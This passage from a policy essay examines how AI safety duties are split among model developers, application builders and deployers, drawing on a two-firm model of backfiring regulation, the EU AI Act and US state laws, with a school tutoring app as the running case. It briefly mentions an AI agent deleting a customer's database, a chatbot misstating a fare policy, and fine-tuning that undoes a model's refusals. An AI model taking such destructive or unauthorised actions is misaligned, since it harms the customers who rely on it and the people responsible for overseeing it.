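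This is a sensible way to stop four companies from blaming one another after a leak. It helps less when every component works and the harm comes from the combination, as in Neumann and Singh's example of the employee whose ordinary bad week became a mental health crisis. Customers also shouldn't have to work out which component failed. In a Canadian case that CoSAI itself mentions, a customer had dealt only with an airline, which had to pay the customer $812.02 because its chatbot had misstated its policy on bereavement fares.

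### Bluntness, enforcement and cost

Curl and Rozenshtein don't choose among the four positions, but several of their criteria help to compare them. They point out that rules become less precise the further they apply from the eventual use. A rule on models suits harms that are recognisable without context, such as the production of child sexual abuse material. It suits virology less well, because the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Rules on uses can be more precise, but someone has to monitor those uses, and that may be a small company without the staff or incentive to do it. Rules on large companies avoid some of the imprecision if they cover procedures, such as testing and security, instead of what a model may answer.

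Rules on large developers are easier to enforce. Curl and Rozenshtein ask whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the powers, expertise and budget to enforce the rule, and whether the penalty is enough to deter. A regulator can monitor ten companies much more easily than thousands of application builders, and criminals who use AI may be anonymous or abroad. Research on deterrence suggests that the chance of getting caught matters far more than the size of the penalty, so money spent on inspectors may do more good than a higher maximum fine.

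The cost criterion comes from accident law, which often places liability on the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein admit that people will disagree about who that is. For example, if someone relies on false medical information from a chatbot, the developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the builder could have added a warning, and the user could have asked a doctor.

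Other cases are clearer. The developer can make a model resist hidden instructions at the lowest cost, and the builder can do the same for restricting database permissions. Since the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost changes with the harm, this criterion supports dividing duties by role. For harms that are recognizable without context, such as abuse images, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that joint and several liability may be appropriate. A victim could then claim the full amount from any company in the chain, and the companies would settle the shares among themselves.

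All three criteria treat each party's behaviour as fixed, but a company may do less about safety once it knows the law obliges another company to do more.

### A rule that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine that response with a mathematical model of two firms. A general-purpose developer makes an AI model, and a specialist, the equivalent of an application builder, adapts it for sale. The events happen in a fixed order:

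1. A regulator announces a safety floor, meaning a minimum level of safety, for one firm or both.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how much safety to build in, and pays for it.
4. The builder sees the result and chooses how much to add. The product then goes on sale.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

In the simplest version, the firms choose only safety, which is a single number. Call the level after the developer's work *b*₀ and the final level *b*₁. Revenue rises in proportion to *b*₁, because customers pay more for a safer product. Each firm's cost is the square of what it contributes, so every further improvement costs more than the last. With revenue split equally and all other constants set to 1, the profits are

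developer: ½*b*₁ − *b*₀²

builder: ½*b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)².

Without regulation, each firm adds safety until the next small improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Both stop at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875. The developer has no reason to contribute less. If it contributed nothing, the builder would still add only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125.

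Now suppose the regulator requires the builder, but not the developer, to reach a safety of 0.49. The product becomes slightly less safe, falling from 0.5 without the rule to 0.49. The developer knows that the builder must deliver 0.49 regardless, so it can contribute nothing and still collect half the revenue, which gives it 0.245. The builder does all the safety work and earns 0.0049, barely more than it would get by walking away.

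A lower floor can reduce safety more. With these numbers, the developer gains by stopping work whenever the floor is between 0.375 and 0.5, so a floor of 0.38 would cut the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.38. A floor of 0.3 would have no effect, because the developer would earn only 0.15 by stopping.

The table gives the results for four sets of rules, worked out from the paper's formulas with revenue split equally throughout.

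| Floor for developer | Floor for finished product | Developer adds | Builder adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict minimum safety standard that applies only to the application builder makes the product safer, but the model developer then contributes just enough to keep the builder in business and takes all the profit. In a market with many builders, those with slightly higher costs would have to drop out.

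With floors on both firms, the product is twice as safe as without regulation and both firms earn more. They could not have reached this result through an informal agreement. If the developer contributed 0.5 because the builder had promised to do the same, the builder would earn 0.3125 by breaking its promise and adding 0.25, but only 0.25 by keeping it. A broken promise would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement, so it would not take the risk. The law makes the promise believable, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation, though they can have less admirable reasons too.

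Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue, some weak floor on the builder will lower safety. The larger the developer's share, the wider the range of harmful floors. In the paper's example, the firms renegotiate the split once they know the rule. The developer ends up with 88% of the revenue, the builder makes no profit, and safety again falls to 0.49. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the firms choose performance as well as safety, and found that some rules were harmful and others helpful.

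### How far the result applies to real companies

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer illustrates the mechanism with restaurants. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but required nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks. He also says the model doesn't measure any existing law and can't show whether policymakers should use audits, taxes or liability.

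The result depends on the strong assumptions that customers pay for safety, each firm can predict exactly what the other will do, and the regulator enforces the floor perfectly. It also assumes that a unit of safety from the builder is as good as one from the developer, which is often untrue. If the developer stopped training its model to resist hidden instructions, the tutoring company could not make up the difference however much it spent. The developer would then risk losing the sale, so it would have less reason to stop that training.

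A large model developer sells to thousands of application builders and runs its own products, so a rule that applied only to school tutoring apps would hardly change how it trained its next model. Giving a duty only to builders seems riskiest when either firm could do the work, such as filtering answers about self-harm or testing safeguards in Telugu. The developer might reasonably stop doing that work if the law assigned it to the builder, and a builder with two programmers would probably do it worse.

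"Weak" here means a floor at or below the level of safety the firms would have reached anyway. A regulator can't easily find out what that level is, particularly if companies exaggerate how much they already do. This is an argument for putting some duty on both firms, even when one of them seems the natural target. The numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates, because nobody has measured the cost of a unit of safety.

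### The EU's division of duties

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to dividing duties by role. Early drafts dealt only with end uses, as Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains, but the final version also covers developers of general-purpose models. This is roughly how it would apply to the tutor:

| Role in the Act | In the tutor's case | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
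| Provider of a general-purpose model | Model developer | Document how it built and tested the model, and tell builders what they need to know. For the most powerful models, also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| Provider of an AI system | Tutoring company | If the system is high-risk: manage risks, write technical documentation, show that the system conforms to the Act, and design it for logging and human oversight |
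| Deployer | School that gives the tutor to pupils | If the system is high-risk: follow the instructions, train the staff who oversee it, keep logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it poses a risk |

Everything in the last two rows depends on whether the tutor is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate what students have learned. A tutor that only answers questions about bleach and *Macbeth* probably wouldn't be covered. If the company added a feature that marked essays and used the marks to choose the next lesson, the tutor would probably become high-risk, even though the underlying model would be no more dangerous.

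The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The earlier date applies to uses such as education and hiring, and the later one to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act therefore places duties on the developer more than two years before the high-risk duties reach the builder. Laufer and colleagues warn about the reverse arrangement. In one of their examples, a safety floor on the developer alone raised safety slightly, but most developers' duties under the Act concern documentation and do not set a safety floor.

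A builder that changes a model can become a provider of a new one. Teichmann calls for clearer guidance on when this happens, since a start-up that fine-tunes an open model for legal advice needs to know whether it has taken on a model developer's duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, the rough test is whether the changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

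The tutoring company would be far below that limit. If the original model took 10²⁵ calculations to train, a third would be about 3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of lessons takes about 6 × 10¹⁸, or roughly a five-hundred-thousandth of the limit. Yet Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on far less data can undo a model's refusals. The test spares small companies a great deal of paperwork, but it measures computation rather than the effect on safety. Teichmann suggests also looking at how much the model's behaviour has changed and whether the builder has given it a high-risk use. Behaviour would be the better test for safety, though the company would have to test its model to find out whether the change exceeded the limit.

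The Act relaxes some documentation duties for developers that publish their model's weights, on the reasoning that they no longer control what others do with the model. That is fair about later uses, but developers fully control the decision to publish, and a generous exception would reward them for giving up control over those uses. Teichmann notes that it is unclear how open a model must be to qualify for the exception.

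### State laws and a voluntary accord

American law has no equivalent division. California's SB 53 combines two of the approaches. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a kind of threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise, and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the state's attorney general can sue over breaches, but the maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue limit. The share is far smaller for the biggest developers. The penalty will deter them only if the bad publicity costs more than the fine.

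Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act also covers frontier models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

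None of these measures binds the tutoring company, and state laws on companion chatbots may not either. For everyday harms, American law mostly relies on lawsuits. A recent California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own, so a company whose agent deletes a customer's database can't escape liability by blaming the agent. One advantage of lawsuits is that a court can examine the whole chain, from training to the chat window. But they come after the harm, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that they work badly for people who can't afford a lawyer or have each lost only a little.

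### Whether companies comply

There is little evidence on compliance, and some of it is discouraging. The EU requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The company also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the law is unclear about which incidents must be reported, so OpenAI may not have broken it. But the case suggests that a regulator relying on these reports could miss the incidents it most needs to know about.

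Regulators can ask to see reports and published frameworks, but it is much harder to establish whether a law has made any product safer, because companies were already adding safeguards before the laws took effect. Researchers could use the EU's staggered dates to find out, by testing the default protections in several developers' models before and after December 2027, when the high-risk duties reach application builders. If developers weakened filters for European education customers but kept them elsewhere, that would be good evidence of the effect that Laufer and colleagues predict. If nothing changed, their mechanism might still exist but matter little compared with developers' other reasons to invest in safety.

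### What falls to nobody in the tutor's case

Suppose the tutoring company sells to schools in France, builds on a powerful hosted model, and limits its tutor to answering questions, so the tutor isn't high-risk under the AI Act. The developer must document the model and tell the company what it needs to know about the model's limits. The company must tell pupils that they are talking to a machine, and privacy law governs what it does with their messages. The Act doesn't clearly assign several other important jobs to anyone.

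One task is rerunning the tutor's safety tests after a model update or a round of fine-tuning. The company is well placed to do this, but the Act would clearly require such a system of checks only if the tutor were high-risk. Another task is testing the whole chain, from the hosting service to the teacher who receives an alert. The Act also doesn't settle who should respond when a pupil writes in the middle of the night that she wants to hurt herself.

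Contracts could fill these gaps. Following CoSAI's rule of one accountable party for each component, the company could list the jobs and write a name beside each. The school might agree to name a member of staff to handle urgent alerts during term. The supplier probably won't negotiate special terms with a customer that has two programmers, so the company would have to accept whatever notice of model changes the standard contract provides.

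Legislators could help with that by requiring developers to announce changes in a model's safety behaviour and keep the old version available for a few weeks, so that every builder has time to test. They could also require builders of products for children to run those tests. These duties would set a minimum standard for both groups without burdening them much. The tutoring company would lose perhaps two days of work with each update, and its supplier would have to run two versions of a model for a while.
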